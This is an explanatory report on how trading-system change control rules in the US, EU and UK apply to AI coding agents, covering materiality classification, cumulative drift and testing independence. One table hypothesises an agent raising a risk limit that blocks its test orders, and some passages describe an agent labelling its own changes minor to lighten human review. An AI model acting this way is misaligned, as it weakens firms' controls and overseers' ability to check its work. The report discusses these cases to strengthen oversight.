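# What trading system change control rules imply for AI coding agents in finance

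## How software changes reach a trading system, and which rules apply

Change control is how an organisation classifies, tests, approves, releases and records changes to its software. Most businesses set their own procedures, but in financial markets the law also regulates them, because computers send, match and clear most orders, and one bad line of code can produce thousands of wrong orders before anybody notices. US and EU regulators wrote most of the rules between 2010 and 2017, after a series of expensive accidents.

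The rules' drafters assumed that people write programs. Since then, firms have begun to use coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and make changes to software over many steps, running tools and tests as they go. An agent can do a programmer's work, but it is not an employee, has no line manager and bears no legal responsibility. The steps a change goes through on its way to the market show where these differences matter.

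### One change, from request to review

A broker's order router is the program that decides which exchange or other trading venue gets each customer's order. If an exchange starts to offer a new order type, such as one that waits at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and customers want to use it, the broker has to change the router. The change might take a few hundred lines of code, but even small changes to routers can cause large losses. In 2012, a faulty release of router code cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour.

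The change begins when someone on the trading desk describes what the router should do. A developer then writes a specification that covers what the new message looks like, what happens if the exchange rejects it, and what to do when trading in the stock has halted and there is no midpoint. A coding agent can do much of this. Given the request and access to the firm's code, it can find every place where the router handles existing order types, draft a plan, and list the cases that the request left open. Someone still has to decide how to handle those cases, because otherwise the agent may guess.

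The firm then classifies the change, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. A spelling correction in a log file shouldn't need the same approvals as a new order type. The classification also has legal effects. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, imposes duties for a "substantial update" of a trading algorithm and for a "material change" in production, the live environment that handles real orders. In the US, *Regulation SCI* (2014), in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations, requires exchanges to write their own reasonable criteria for which changes are material. An agent can propose a classification based on the files it expects to change.

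The next step is writing the code, which few rules cover. RTS 6 requires firms to set their development and testing methods in advance and to employ enough staff who understand the systems. Otherwise, firms decide how their programmers work. An agent changes this step most. It edits the router's files, runs the existing tests, reads the error messages, and repeats this until the tests pass, and there may be nobody watching each step.

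Some tests check one small function at a time. A conformance test checks that the router works correctly with the exchange. Under RTS 6, it must show that the firm's system interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic (the rules that pair buyers with sellers) and correctly processes the venue's data. The firm must also check, in an environment separate from production, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. An agent can write both the code and many of these tests, and can run the tests if the firm gives it access.

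Approval usually takes two steps. A colleague reads the changed lines, which is called code review, and then someone with authority signs off the release. For the second step, RTS 6 explicitly requires a person designated by senior management to authorise any deployment or substantial update of an algorithm that leads to order execution. It also requires a designated person to review each material change to the production environment, in a depth proportionate to the size of the change. An agent can summarise the change for these people and revise the code in response to their comments. Some firms may have a second agent review the first agent's work, but this is not the same as review by a person.

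A cautious broker first releases the new order type for one stock on one exchange and monitors how it behaves. Before an algorithm goes live, RTS 6 requires the firm to set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of venues it can reach. A chain of scripts normally copies the approved code to the production servers. Starting that chain is technically no harder than starting a test for an agent with the right credentials, so it is the firm's permissions that keep most agents out of production.

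RTS 6 requires the firm to keep a record of each material change to trading software, showing when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. Version control software, which stores every past state of the code, captures most of this automatically as the work proceeds. When an agent makes the change, the software might record the name of the employee who started the task, a shared account or the agent itself.

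The last step is a yearly review, which covers the whole system and its governance as well as individual changes. EU investment firms carry out a self-assessment, in which the risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. Regulation SCI requires US exchanges to have "objective personnel" carry out the review. An agent can gather the evidence, but if agents also greatly increase the number of changes, each review will have much more to cover.

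### Three degrees of use

How far an agent upsets this process depends on how much of it the firm hands over.

In the lightest use of AI, the tool suggests the next few lines of code and the programmer accepts or rejects them. Someone who knows what the program is for has at least seen every line, and change control works much as it did before.

In the next arrangement, an agent writes the change and a person approves it. American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* describes this pattern at Goldman Sachs, where Argenti is the technology chief. Developers identify an outcome, set the specifications, let the agent do the coding and review the results. The process still has an author and an approver, as in ordinary code review, but the reviewer may be the first person to understand the change instead of the second.

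In the most autonomous case, an agent both writes and releases the change. A person may have approved a general policy, such as allowing the agent to release any configuration change that passes a given set of tests, but no person approved the specific change. This is hard to reconcile with the EU requirement that a designated person authorise any substantial update to a trading algorithm. It is less clear whether the rules allow smaller changes to be released this way.

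These degrees each describe a single change, and a firm can use all of them in one afternoon. The second and third can be hard to tell apart, because a developer who quickly approves forty agent-written changes in a morning has formally approved each one but may not have reviewed them carefully.

### How far finance has gone

The broadest figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that answered about software development, 42% had fully deployed AI for it, the highest share for any use, and another 33% were piloting or developing it. On a separate question, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, including 23% that had gone beyond piloting.

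The survey does not show that half of all trading firms run coding agents. "Software development" includes simple suggestion tools as well as agents, and "agentic AI" includes customer service and many other uses. The firms volunteered and reported on themselves. More than a third had fewer than 50 employees, so the sample does not closely represent the large brokers and exchanges that handle most trading. The answers are also about a year old, and the field changes quickly, so actual use has probably grown.

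The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives more direct evidence of how autonomous firms' AI agents are. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, and coding agents were among the most common types. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, while 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. These categories cover agents of every kind, so they don't show how many firms let an agent release software. The 2% figure may be strong evidence that firms are avoiding agents that release their own code, but an agent that releases low-risk changes once they pass a fixed set of tests could be in the 46% group.

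Letting AI write trading software is also a separate decision from letting AI trade. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times, reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, found no sign that firms were using generative AI directly in trading. An agent could still have written parts of the router that carries a human trader's order.

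Goldman is the best-documented case. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to deploy hundreds of copies of Devin, an autonomous coding agent from the startup Cognition, alongside nearly 12,000 human engineers. By May 2026, Argenti's preferred measure was how fast those engineers move from idea to production, according to *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Change control is a large part of getting from idea to production, so a firm that manages by this measure has a reason to want faster change control.

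PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported in November that Goldman had since restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management. The bank had earlier encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications. Other banks have taken different approaches. MUFG built an in-house alternative to Anthropic's Claude Code, and BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through a centrally governed platform. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds the developers responsible for the code they add to the shared store under their own names.

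These are all banks. Comparable public statements from exchanges and specialist trading firms are hard to find, and this gap matters because a bad change does damage fastest in their systems. The banks' statements also call for some scepticism. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises caution about adoption claims because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a good way to measure the return.

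### The rules and who they cover

The rules for changing trading software depend on where the firm is and whether it sends orders or matches them. No single rulebook covers every step from request to review.

| Rule | Who it covers | Year | Stages it touches | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | US brokers with direct access to a trading venue, or that give customers access | 2010 | Release (pre-trade controls), recording, yearly review | Binding |
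| Regulation SCI | US stock exchanges, clearing agencies, large alternative trading systems, some market data providers | 2014 | Classification, testing, controls over changes, recording, reports to the SEC, yearly review | Binding |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokers that belong to FINRA, the industry's self-regulator | 2014 | General duty to supervise; names no stage of software change | Binding |
| FINRA Regulatory Notice 15-09 | FINRA members that use algorithmic strategies | 2015 | Testing, approval, release, recording, review | Guidance |
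| CFTC system safeguards | US futures exchanges, swap trading platforms, derivatives clearing houses, swap data repositories | 2016 (major revision) | Request, testing, approval, advance notice of material changes, review | Binding |
| RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | 2017 | Classification, testing, approval, release, recording, yearly review | Binding |
| RTS 7 (Delegated Regulation 2017/584) | EU trading venues | 2017 | Testing, approval, release, review | Binding |
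| DORA | Most EU financial firms, including brokers, venues and clearing houses | 2022, in application since 2025 | Classification, testing, approval, release, recording, review | Binding |
| UK versions of RTS 6 and RTS 7 | UK investment firms and trading venues | 2017, kept after Brexit | As for the EU originals | Binding |
| PRA Supervisory Statement 5/18 | UK banks and large investment firms that trade by algorithm | 2018 | Testing, approval, release, recording | Guidance |
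| UK operational resilience rules | UK banks, exchanges and larger investment firms | 2022 | No single stage; firms must keep important services running through disruption | Binding |

(The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, and the PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.)

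The rules cover software changes unevenly. If the broker with the new order type trades in the EU, RTS 6 and DORA together cover nearly every step described above. For an American broker, Regulation SCI applies only if it also runs an alternative trading system, a private venue, above certain volumes. One of the thresholds is 1% of average daily dollar volume in listed US stocks in at least four of the past six months. The Market Access Rule does apply, but it covers checks on orders and does not list steps for changing code. Most of the stage-by-stage advice is in FINRA's 2015 notice, which is guidance. The exchange that invented the order type must test the change before implementing it and, if the change is material, include it in a quarterly report to the SEC.

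A firm that departs from guidance does not break a rule just by doing so, but a supervisor can use the guidance to judge whether the firm's controls were reasonable. Under Regulation SCI, an exchange's policies on capacity, resilience and security count as reasonable if they follow current standards from a recognised body, though the exchange can comply in other ways. A voluntary standard can therefore have legal effect, and a standard-setter could change what counts as good practice for agents without anyone amending the regulation.

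None of these texts mentions coding agents, but most still apply, since a firm owes the same duties whoever or whatever wrote the code. However, the duties may not serve their original purposes when an agent writes it. Code review is meant to have a second person check the work, and a record of "the person that has made the change" is meant to give a supervisor someone to question. In 2026 FMSB still described accountability for trading AI in terms of "human coders, traders and managers".

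The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that the volume and speed of AI-written code are making manual review increasingly ineffective. This is the researchers' judgement, as they surveyed firms about the loss of human oversight in general and did not measure how well anyone reviews code. In *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, Yadav (2026) similarly argues that firms can now rewrite payment systems' code faster than they can check its reliability. But an agent can also write more tests than most programmers have patience for and leave a fuller log of its work, which may make some duties easier to meet. The question at each stage is whether duties written for human programmers still achieve their purpose when an agent writes the code.

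## Deciding which changes count as material

Under RTS 6, if a firm classes a change to its trading software as minor, it doesn't have to have someone designated by senior management review the change, repeat the conformance test, or record who made and approved the change. Some firms set stricter rules for themselves, but the heaviest legal duties apply only once someone has classed the change as material. So if an AI agent proposes how to class its own change, it is also proposing how closely people should check it.

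### Where the rules draw the line

The European Commission's RTS 6 uses four phrases for changes that trigger requirements, and its chapter on testing and deployment defines none of them. A "substantial update" requires authorisation, and a "material update" requires conformance testing. "Substantial changes" to the trading system, or to its access to a venue, require further testing, and a "material change" must be reviewed and recorded. The UK version uses the same wording. Read literally, a change could be material enough to need recording but not substantial enough to need authorisation, and each firm has to decide for itself whether the two words set different thresholds.

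Firms must tell the traders in charge of an algorithm and the compliance and risk functions about any change to the functionality of their systems, whether or not the change is material. This is easy when developers release a few changes a month, but when an agent produces thirty in a day, the firm may send every notice without anyone reading them.

In the US, exchanges, clearing agencies and other entities covered by Regulation SCI use their own written criteria to decide which system changes are material under Rule 1003(a). They must report completed, ongoing and planned material changes within 30 days of the end of each quarter. In the 2014 release adopting the rule, the SEC explained that it had dropped its own detailed definition because these entities differ too much in size, technology and business model, and each is best placed to judge its own systems. Under that definition, one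 example of a material change was a reconfiguration that would alter throughput or storage by more than five percent. An exchange may still choose to use that figure.

The SEC also stated that the main purpose of these reports is to keep its staff informed, not to prevent disruptions, and acknowledged that non-material changes can cause disruptions too. An exchange has to test its changes whether or not it classifies them as material. Its criteria for the quarterly report identify the changes a supervisor needs to hear about, and it would be a mistake to reuse them unaltered to decide how carefully someone should read an agent's code.

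The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, published the closest thing to an official definition of the EU terms in February 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives "material change" and "substantial update" the same meaning. Both cover any change to an algorithm, trading system or strategy that "may alter" its behaviour, its risk or its compliance with the rules. The briefing is not binding, though national supervisors can use it in their inspections. Because of the word "may", a firm that calls a change minor needs some reason to think it won't alter behaviour, beyond the fact that nobody intended it to.

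ESMA then gives a non-exhaustive list of types of change after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. The last column below illustrates how each type might occur in an agent's work.

| Type of change | Examples from ESMA | How an agent might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A new way of setting price, timing or quantity | Rewrites a formula to fix a failing test |
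| Execution behaviour | Different order types, slicing or routing | Adds the midpoint order to the router |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Adds one line to a list of permitted stocks |
| Risk controls | Different thresholds, alert triggers or kill switch logic (the kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders at once) | Raises a limit that keeps blocking its test orders |
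| External dependencies | New providers or data feeds, changed trading systems or access arrangements | Switches to a newer version of a price feed |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retrained or modified machine learning components | Retrains a forecasting model on recent data |

Several of these changes can take a single line of code. A firm that classifies changes by the number of lines would approve a new stock or a higher order limit with little review, but closely review a long, harmless rewrite of a reporting screen.

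A change can also bring a program within the scope of RTS 6 for the first time. ESMA does not count a router as algorithmic trading if it only chooses the venue, but does if it also sets anything else about the order, such as its price or timing. If an agent improves a simple router by letting it reprice unfilled orders, the firm may have deployed a trading algorithm without deciding to.

### How trading firms apply the test

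A definition of a material change is only useful if people apply it consistently. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read the firms' latest RTS 6 self-assessments and validation reports, then followed up on specific areas, partly in meetings. Most of the firms had a clear, consistent definition of a material change, and many trained their staff on it. But some had not clearly documented the definition, and their boards received no management information about deployments.

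The FCA published no counts, so "some" could mean two firms or four. After the review, the FCA used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. The FCA didn't say which shortcomings the attestations concerned.

An unwritten definition of a material change is a bigger problem once agents make the changes. A developer who has maintained the router for ten years may know which changes are dangerous without a written definition, but an agent has only the instructions and documents the firm gives it and what it can guess from the code.

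The FCA also found that some firms looked for false negatives, meaning changes that staff should have classed as material but hadn't. This practice would also work well for changes that agents classify. Each month, a firm could draw a random sample of the changes marked minor and have a person classify them again without seeing the first label. If an agent has marked 1,000 changes as minor, and the person judges 4 in a sample of 100 to be material, then around 40 material changes have probably gone through without the checks they needed. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is much better than having none.

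### Small edits, refactoring and library updates

Human developers tend to bundle their edits because every release requires time and paperwork. An agent has less reason to do so and can split one task into dozens of small changes, each easy to read and to classify as minor.

Refactoring is harder to classify. It means reorganising code without altering what the program does, so a successful refactoring should rarely be material. But calling a change a refactoring only describes what its author meant to do. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,998 commits (saved sets of edits) that coding agents had made in open-source Java projects. The agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of them. Those commits contained 32,611 of the 51,412 refactorings detected. The rest, more than a third, were in commits that did not declare refactoring as an aim, so a firm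 that sorts changes by their descriptions would not know about them.

In the commits that aimed at refactoring, changing a variable's type was the second most common operation, at 6.8%. This is harmless in most programs, but in an order router it might turn an exact decimal price into a floating-point number, which stores many decimal fractions only approximately. After rounding, the order could go out one price step away from the correct price. Horikawa and colleagues measured how refactoring affected the structure of the code, such as the size and complexity of its parts, but not whether programs behaved the same afterwards, so their study gives no rate for such errors.

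A firm can check whether a change is minor by replaying a recorded day of market data through the old and new versions and comparing the orders. If they match in price, size, venue and timing, the firm has decent evidence that it is. Timing matters because if the new version is tidier but slower, its orders will reach the exchange later and may trade at a different price. Even a perfect match is not proof, since the recorded day may not have included a trading halt.

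Library updates have the opposite problem, because a tiny edit can replace thousands of lines of running code. A library is ready-made code that a program uses, usually from outside the firm. An agent may update one by changing a single version number, perhaps just to clear an error message. ESMA's examples of external dependencies don't include libraries, but its general definition is wide enough to cover them. A new version of the library that reads an exchange's messages may well alter how the router behaves, while an update to the one that draws charts for a weekly report almost certainly won't. Before it can classify an update, the firm needs to know which parts of the trading system use the library, and agents can help trace this.

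### How minor changes add up

ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change in a model's output without anybody testing it. Recalibration means retuning a model's settings, so the warning isn't about coding agents, but an agent's small code changes could add up in the same way.

Suppose a firm treats a change as material if it moves the average order size by more than 5%. Over two months, an agent makes 40 changes to help orders fill faster, and each one raises the average by 0.5%. Every change passes as minor. Because each increase applies to an average that has already grown, the total increase after *n* changes is

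1.005ⁿ − 1

which for 40 changes comes to about 22%. The firm's orders are now more than a fifth larger, and at no point did its rules call for a full review.

The firm went wrong by comparing each version only with the one just before it. It should also have compared each version with a fixed baseline, namely the last version that went through full testing and approval. If the average order at that point was 1,000 shares, the figures look like this:

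| Changes since the baseline | Average order (shares) | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 1,046 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 1,051 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 40 | 1,221 | 0.5% | 22.1% |

Nothing in the third column triggers a full review, but the fourth column crosses the threshold at the tenth change. The firm then tests and approves that version as a whole and makes it the new baseline. At the same rate, the next full reviews come at the 20th, 30th and 40th changes, so the firm does four instead of forty or none.

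If the baseline moves after each approval, four increases of about 5% each compound to about 22%, while each reviewer sees only a modest increase. To help with this, the firm could keep a second baseline, fixed for a year at the version covered by its last annual self-assessment, and show every reviewer the total drift from it.

The measurements have to use the same recorded market data each time, or a busy trading week will look like a change in the code. One measure is also not enough, because an agent's edits might leave the average order size unchanged while doubling the number of cancelled orders, or making the largest orders much larger and the small ones smaller.

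ESMA already expects firms to add up orders in this way. When an algorithm slices a large order into small ones, the firm should check the running total as well as each slice, so that a program stuck in a loop can't send more than the original order. In 2014 the SEC acknowledged that systems changes that are not material individually can be material in aggregate. Its example was a series of small steps towards one broad change, which somebody has planned and can report. Nobody may have planned the drift from an agent's edits, in which case nobody knows there is a series to report.

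### When the firm replaces the model behind the agent

Newer AI models appear every few months, and it isn't obvious whether the rules cover replacing the model that a coding agent runs on. On the most natural reading, the replacement is not a material change to the trading system. ESMA's list concerns the trading system and the things it depends on, and does not name the tools that write it. The entry for machine learning applies to models inside the trading system, such as one that forecasts prices. Replacing the coding agent's model does not change any running code, and any edit the new model makes will go through change control.

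Replacing the model behind a coding agent may change the development and testing methods that RTS 6 requires firms to set in advance. If a firm's methods rely on an agent, a different model can alter them in practice, for example by writing fewer tests or making assumptions where the old model would have requested clarification. Even a detailed description of those methods is therefore incomplete if it omits the model.

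Replacing the model matters most where the agent also proposes the classification. The new model might classify as minor some changes that the old one would have classified as material, so fewer changes would reach human reviewers even though the firm's policy hadn't changed. The firm can test for this before switching by having the new model classify a few hundred past changes that people have already classified, including some difficult ones, and checking where the labels differ.

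For US exchanges, which changes count as material depends partly on how they have built their networks. Development and testing systems are not among the core systems that Regulation SCI covers. But the SEC noted that they can count as "indirect SCI systems" if the exchange has not walled them off and a breach of them would be reasonably likely to pose a security threat to the core systems. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Regulation SCI* (2015), which has no legal force, adds that the connection doesn't have to be direct. An agent that can reach the release scripts could therefore bring its own environment into scope, but only for the rule's security provisions. A change of model would then belong in the quarterly report if it met the exchange's own criteria for a material change to the security of that environment.

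### Whether all agent-written code should count as material

A firm could avoid many of these difficulties by treating everything an agent writes as material. The agent would no longer influence how closely people check its work, and a change mislabelled as refactoring would get the same review as any other. The policy also fits the word "may" in ESMA's definition, at least where nobody at the firm understands the code well enough to rule out an effect. It has a loose precedent too, since some of the firms in the FCA's review required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not.

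The main objection to treating every change as material is the time that reviews would take. If agents make 200 changes a week and a proper review takes two hours, the firm needs ten full-time reviewers. RTS 6 allows lighter reviews for smaller changes, but a manager who quickly approves 200 changes a week will probably approve the dangerous one too. At an exchange, the policy would also fill the quarterly report with trivial changes. The SEC agreed that requiring notice of every systems change would be burdensome.

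Agent-written code is also hard to define. A developer might accept an agent's draft, rewrite half of it and ask the agent to tidy up the result. If a firm attaches a heavy process to agent-written code, its developers have a reason to call that code their own, and the firm ends up knowing less about where its software came from.

The alternative view is that risk depends on what the code does, not who wrote it. A person who mistypes one digit in a price limit can do far more damage than an agent that rewrites the whole reporting module. The existing tests are closer to this view, since neither ESMA nor the SEC made authorship a criterion. ESMA's definition is based on behaviour, risk and compliance, and the SEC wrote that materiality depends on facts such as the reason for a change and how it may affect operations.

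This is mostly right, but it assumes the firm knows what the code does. When an experienced developer says a change is harmless, the firm can question her, and her knowledge of the router is real evidence. An agent's explanation can be just as fluent when it is wrong. A single model may also repeat the same misunderstanding about trading halts in every file it edits, whereas twelve developers are unlikely to share it.

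So it makes sense to keep judging whether a change is material by what the code does, and to use authorship to decide how much evidence the firm needs before it calls a change minor. A change to order logic, risk limits, the kill switch or venue access would be material whoever wrote it. Any other change from an agent would count as material until a replay or similar check had shown that the orders stay the same. The cumulative measure would cover all changes, including those by people. The label should come from a person or from fixed rules based on the files changed and the test results, never from the agent's description alone. Some labels will still be wrong, which is a reason to continue the monthly sample even when it finds nothing.

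## Testing code that an agent wrote

A change classed as minor may still need testing. The rules set out what firms and exchanges must test and, in the EU and UK, what kind of environment they must test it in, but they contain very little about who should write the tests. This gap mattered less when a developer wrote the code and a colleague wrote many of the tests. A coding agent can write both, and if it has misread the request, its tests will probably contain the same mistake as its code.

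### What firms and venues have to test

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm's development and testing methods to ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, and that it complies with the firm's obligations under the regulation and with the rules and systems of the venues it reaches. They must also ensure that it avoids disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off if necessary. The firm has to adapt its tests to each market, so tests designed for heavily traded shares may not be enough for an illiquid bond.

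Most of these tests must run outside production, which RTS 6 defines broadly enough to include market data, risk controls and the databases that trading depends on. An agent that can query a live order database during its tests may therefore have broken the separation between testing and production, even if it can't send an order. Firms may use a venue's or vendor's test environment, but they remain fully responsible for the testing.

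In conformance testing, someone outside the firm determines what counts as correct behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires venues to give their members a conformance testing environment and make them use it before a substantial update. The tests cover basic functions such as sending, modifying and cancelling orders, and what happens when the market data feed fails or trading in a stock is suspended. If the agent has misunderstood how the exchange handles a midpoint order, the exchange's test system may expose the error.

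Venues don't check members' other tests as closely. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how, but according to the recitals to RTS 7, the venue doesn't have to validate the method or the results. A firm could give the same certificate whether its own testers or the coding agent designed the tests.

RTS 6 also requires a yearly stress test. The firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and twice the highest trading volume. ESMA accepts that the volume test is harder, because it covers everything from generating an order to processing the finished trade, and expects a "reasonable level of assurance". An agent may make thousands of changes between two yearly tests. One of those changes could slow down the handling of each message without altering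 any order, and the functional tests would still pass.

Venues have a higher target of twice the highest number of messages per second in the past five years. Their testing methods must also ensure, before each update, that the system can handle a significant increase in messages.

Rule 1001(b) of Regulation SCI, in eCFR's *Obligations related to policies and procedures of SCI entities*, requires US exchanges to test every change to their core systems before implementing it. Exchanges must also run periodic capacity stress tests and have a programme to keep their development and testing methods current. An exchange that starts using coding agents without reviewing them would struggle to show that the methods are current.

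DORA also requires firms to examine the code itself. One of its technical standards, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, requires source code reviews that include static testing (analysing the code without running it) and dynamic testing (running it). Firms must look for vulnerabilities and anomalies and make a plan to fix them. The amount of testing depends on how critical the system is. These duties also apply, in proportion to risk, to software developed outside the IT department, such as a tool that a trader builds with an agent.

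### When the same agent writes the tests

An agent's tests of its own code could formally meet many of these duties. The clearest exception is FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, the 2015 guidance for US brokers, which suggests a quality assurance process in which "testing is performed independently of code development". The notice does not define "independently", which in 2015 would naturally have meant by a different person or team. A firm might now argue that a second agent, or even a new session of the same agent, is independent, but a new session uses the same model and may interpret the request in the same way.

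Other rules address independence at different points. DORA's technical standard separates the people who approve changes from those who request and implement them, but for testing it requires only clear roles and effective quality assurance. RTS 7 requires an independent assessor or a separate department to periodically evaluate a venue's performance and capacity, but this is not a test of each change. The DORA standard goes furthest for clearing houses, which must test their systems under simulated stress after a significant change and involve clearing members and clients, as appropriate, in designing and running the tests. These outsiders know what they need from the system and have no stake in the agent's interpretation of the requirements.

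Suppose a customer has an order to buy 1,000 shares at an exchange, and the router asks the exchange to replace it with a midpoint order. The exchange rejects the replacement. At many exchanges the original order then stays live, but the agent wrote the router's code on the assumption that it would be cancelled, so the code sends a new order for 1,000 shares. The agent tests the code against a small simulated exchange that it also wrote. The test passes because the simulated exchange cancels the original whenever it rejects a replacement. In production, both orders may trade, which would leave the customer with 2,000 shares.

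More tests of the same kind, such as 10,000 combinations of price and size, would not help because the agent's simulated exchange would make the same mistake each time. The exchange's conformance test could catch the fault, but only if it includes a rejected replacement. A reviewer who knew the exchange might spot the assumption, but only if she read the simulator's code.

Programmers had this problem before AI because they also wrote tests for their own code. But larger changes usually went through a tester or a business analyst too, who might read the request differently and ask about it. Firms that hand the whole task to an agent lose those conversations, and may not notice because they have more tests than before.

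### Specifications, prompts and test oracles

A test gives the software an input and compares the result with the expected one. A test oracle is an independent statement of what that result should be. For the router, the oracle could be the exchange's technical manual, a specification the trading desk approved, or an answer a person worked out by hand. If the agent derives the expected result from its own reading of the request, a pass shows only that the code does what the agent thought it should do.

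To test for "unintended" behaviour under RTS 6, testers need an oracle, which is a way to tell what the code was intended to do, though RTS 6 doesn't use the term. Bulda and Degtiarenko (2026), in *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding*, argue that informal requests to AI tools may gradually replace full specifications and leave testers without oracles. They work for Exactpro, a software testing company, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, and they don't measure how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible, because writing a specification seems slow when an agent can write the code quickly.

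A prompt like "support the exchange's new midpoint order" leaves out most of what the tests need, such as what to do when the midpoint falls between two permitted prices. The agent will choose a behavior, perhaps a sensible one, but that decision is recorded only in the code. A tester who reads the code to learn what it should do will write tests that confirm whatever it already does.

Prompts alone may also not satisfy DORA. Its technical standard requires firms to have a policy for identifying the requirements for developing and maintaining systems, with particular attention to security requirements and their approval by the business. For smaller firms under DORA's simplified regime, Springlex's *Article 37 ICT systems acquisition, development, and maintenance* is more explicit about timing, requiring the business function to approve clearly specified requirements before development starts.

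An agent can make this easier by drafting the specification. When someone on the trading desk decides the cases the draft leaves open, they can also write down the expected results for a dozen of the most important ones. This might take an hour, and the tests can then check the code against results that did not come from the agent.

FINRA suggests keeping a summary of each algorithm that lets supervisors understand its intended function without reading the code, and the FCA found that many of the trading firms it reviewed already kept descriptions of intended behaviour. A summary is usually too short to specify what should happen after a rejected order, but comparing the code with it could reveal that an agent has given an algorithm a new purpose.

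### How much shared mistakes matter

Independence matters because it affects how many faulty changes pass the tests. If the tests are fully independent of the code, the share of all changes that contain a fault and still pass is *f* × *m*, where *f* is the share of changes that contain a fault and *m* is the share of faults that independent tests miss. For example, if 2% of changes contain a fault and the tests miss 10% of faults, 0.2% of all changes are faulty and still pass.

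Now suppose that for a share *s* of the faults, the tests contain the same misunderstanding as the code and so always miss them. The tests still catch most of the others. The share of changes that escape becomes

*f* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

If *s* is 30%, this is 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.74%. The firm releases almost four times as many faulty changes as it would with independent tests. These numbers are illustrative, but they can show which improvements help most.

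| Tests | Shared misunderstanding (*s*) | Missed otherwise (*m*) | Faulty changes released per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0% | 10% | 20 |
| Written by the same agent | 30% | 10% | 74 |
| Same agent, far more tests | 30% | 1% | 61 |
| Same number of tests, more independence | 10% | 10% | 38 |

Making the tests ten times better at finding ordinary faults prevents only 13 of the 74 escapes, while cutting the shared misunderstandings from 30% to 10% prevents 36. The agent can't reduce escapes below 60 per 10,000 by adding tests while *s* stays at 30%.

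Firms often measure the quality of their tests by planting small errors in the code, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", and counting how many the tests catch. This gives a rough estimate of *m*, but it doesn't measure *s*, because the planted errors don't come from misunderstandings the agent had when it wrote the tests. To estimate *s*, a firm could have people write separate tests for a sample of changes, working only from the specification. It would then count how many of the faults found this way were missed by the agent's tests because those tests were based on the same assumption as the code.

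### Evidence that separate programs fail together

The best-known experiment on this problem is from the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. The reliability calculations for this method, called N-version programming, assumed that the versions would fail independently.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million more tests and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked 28th program,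 which they treated as correct.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than expected, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had revealed. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

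*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different companies' agents and in different languages shared faults, many of which came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

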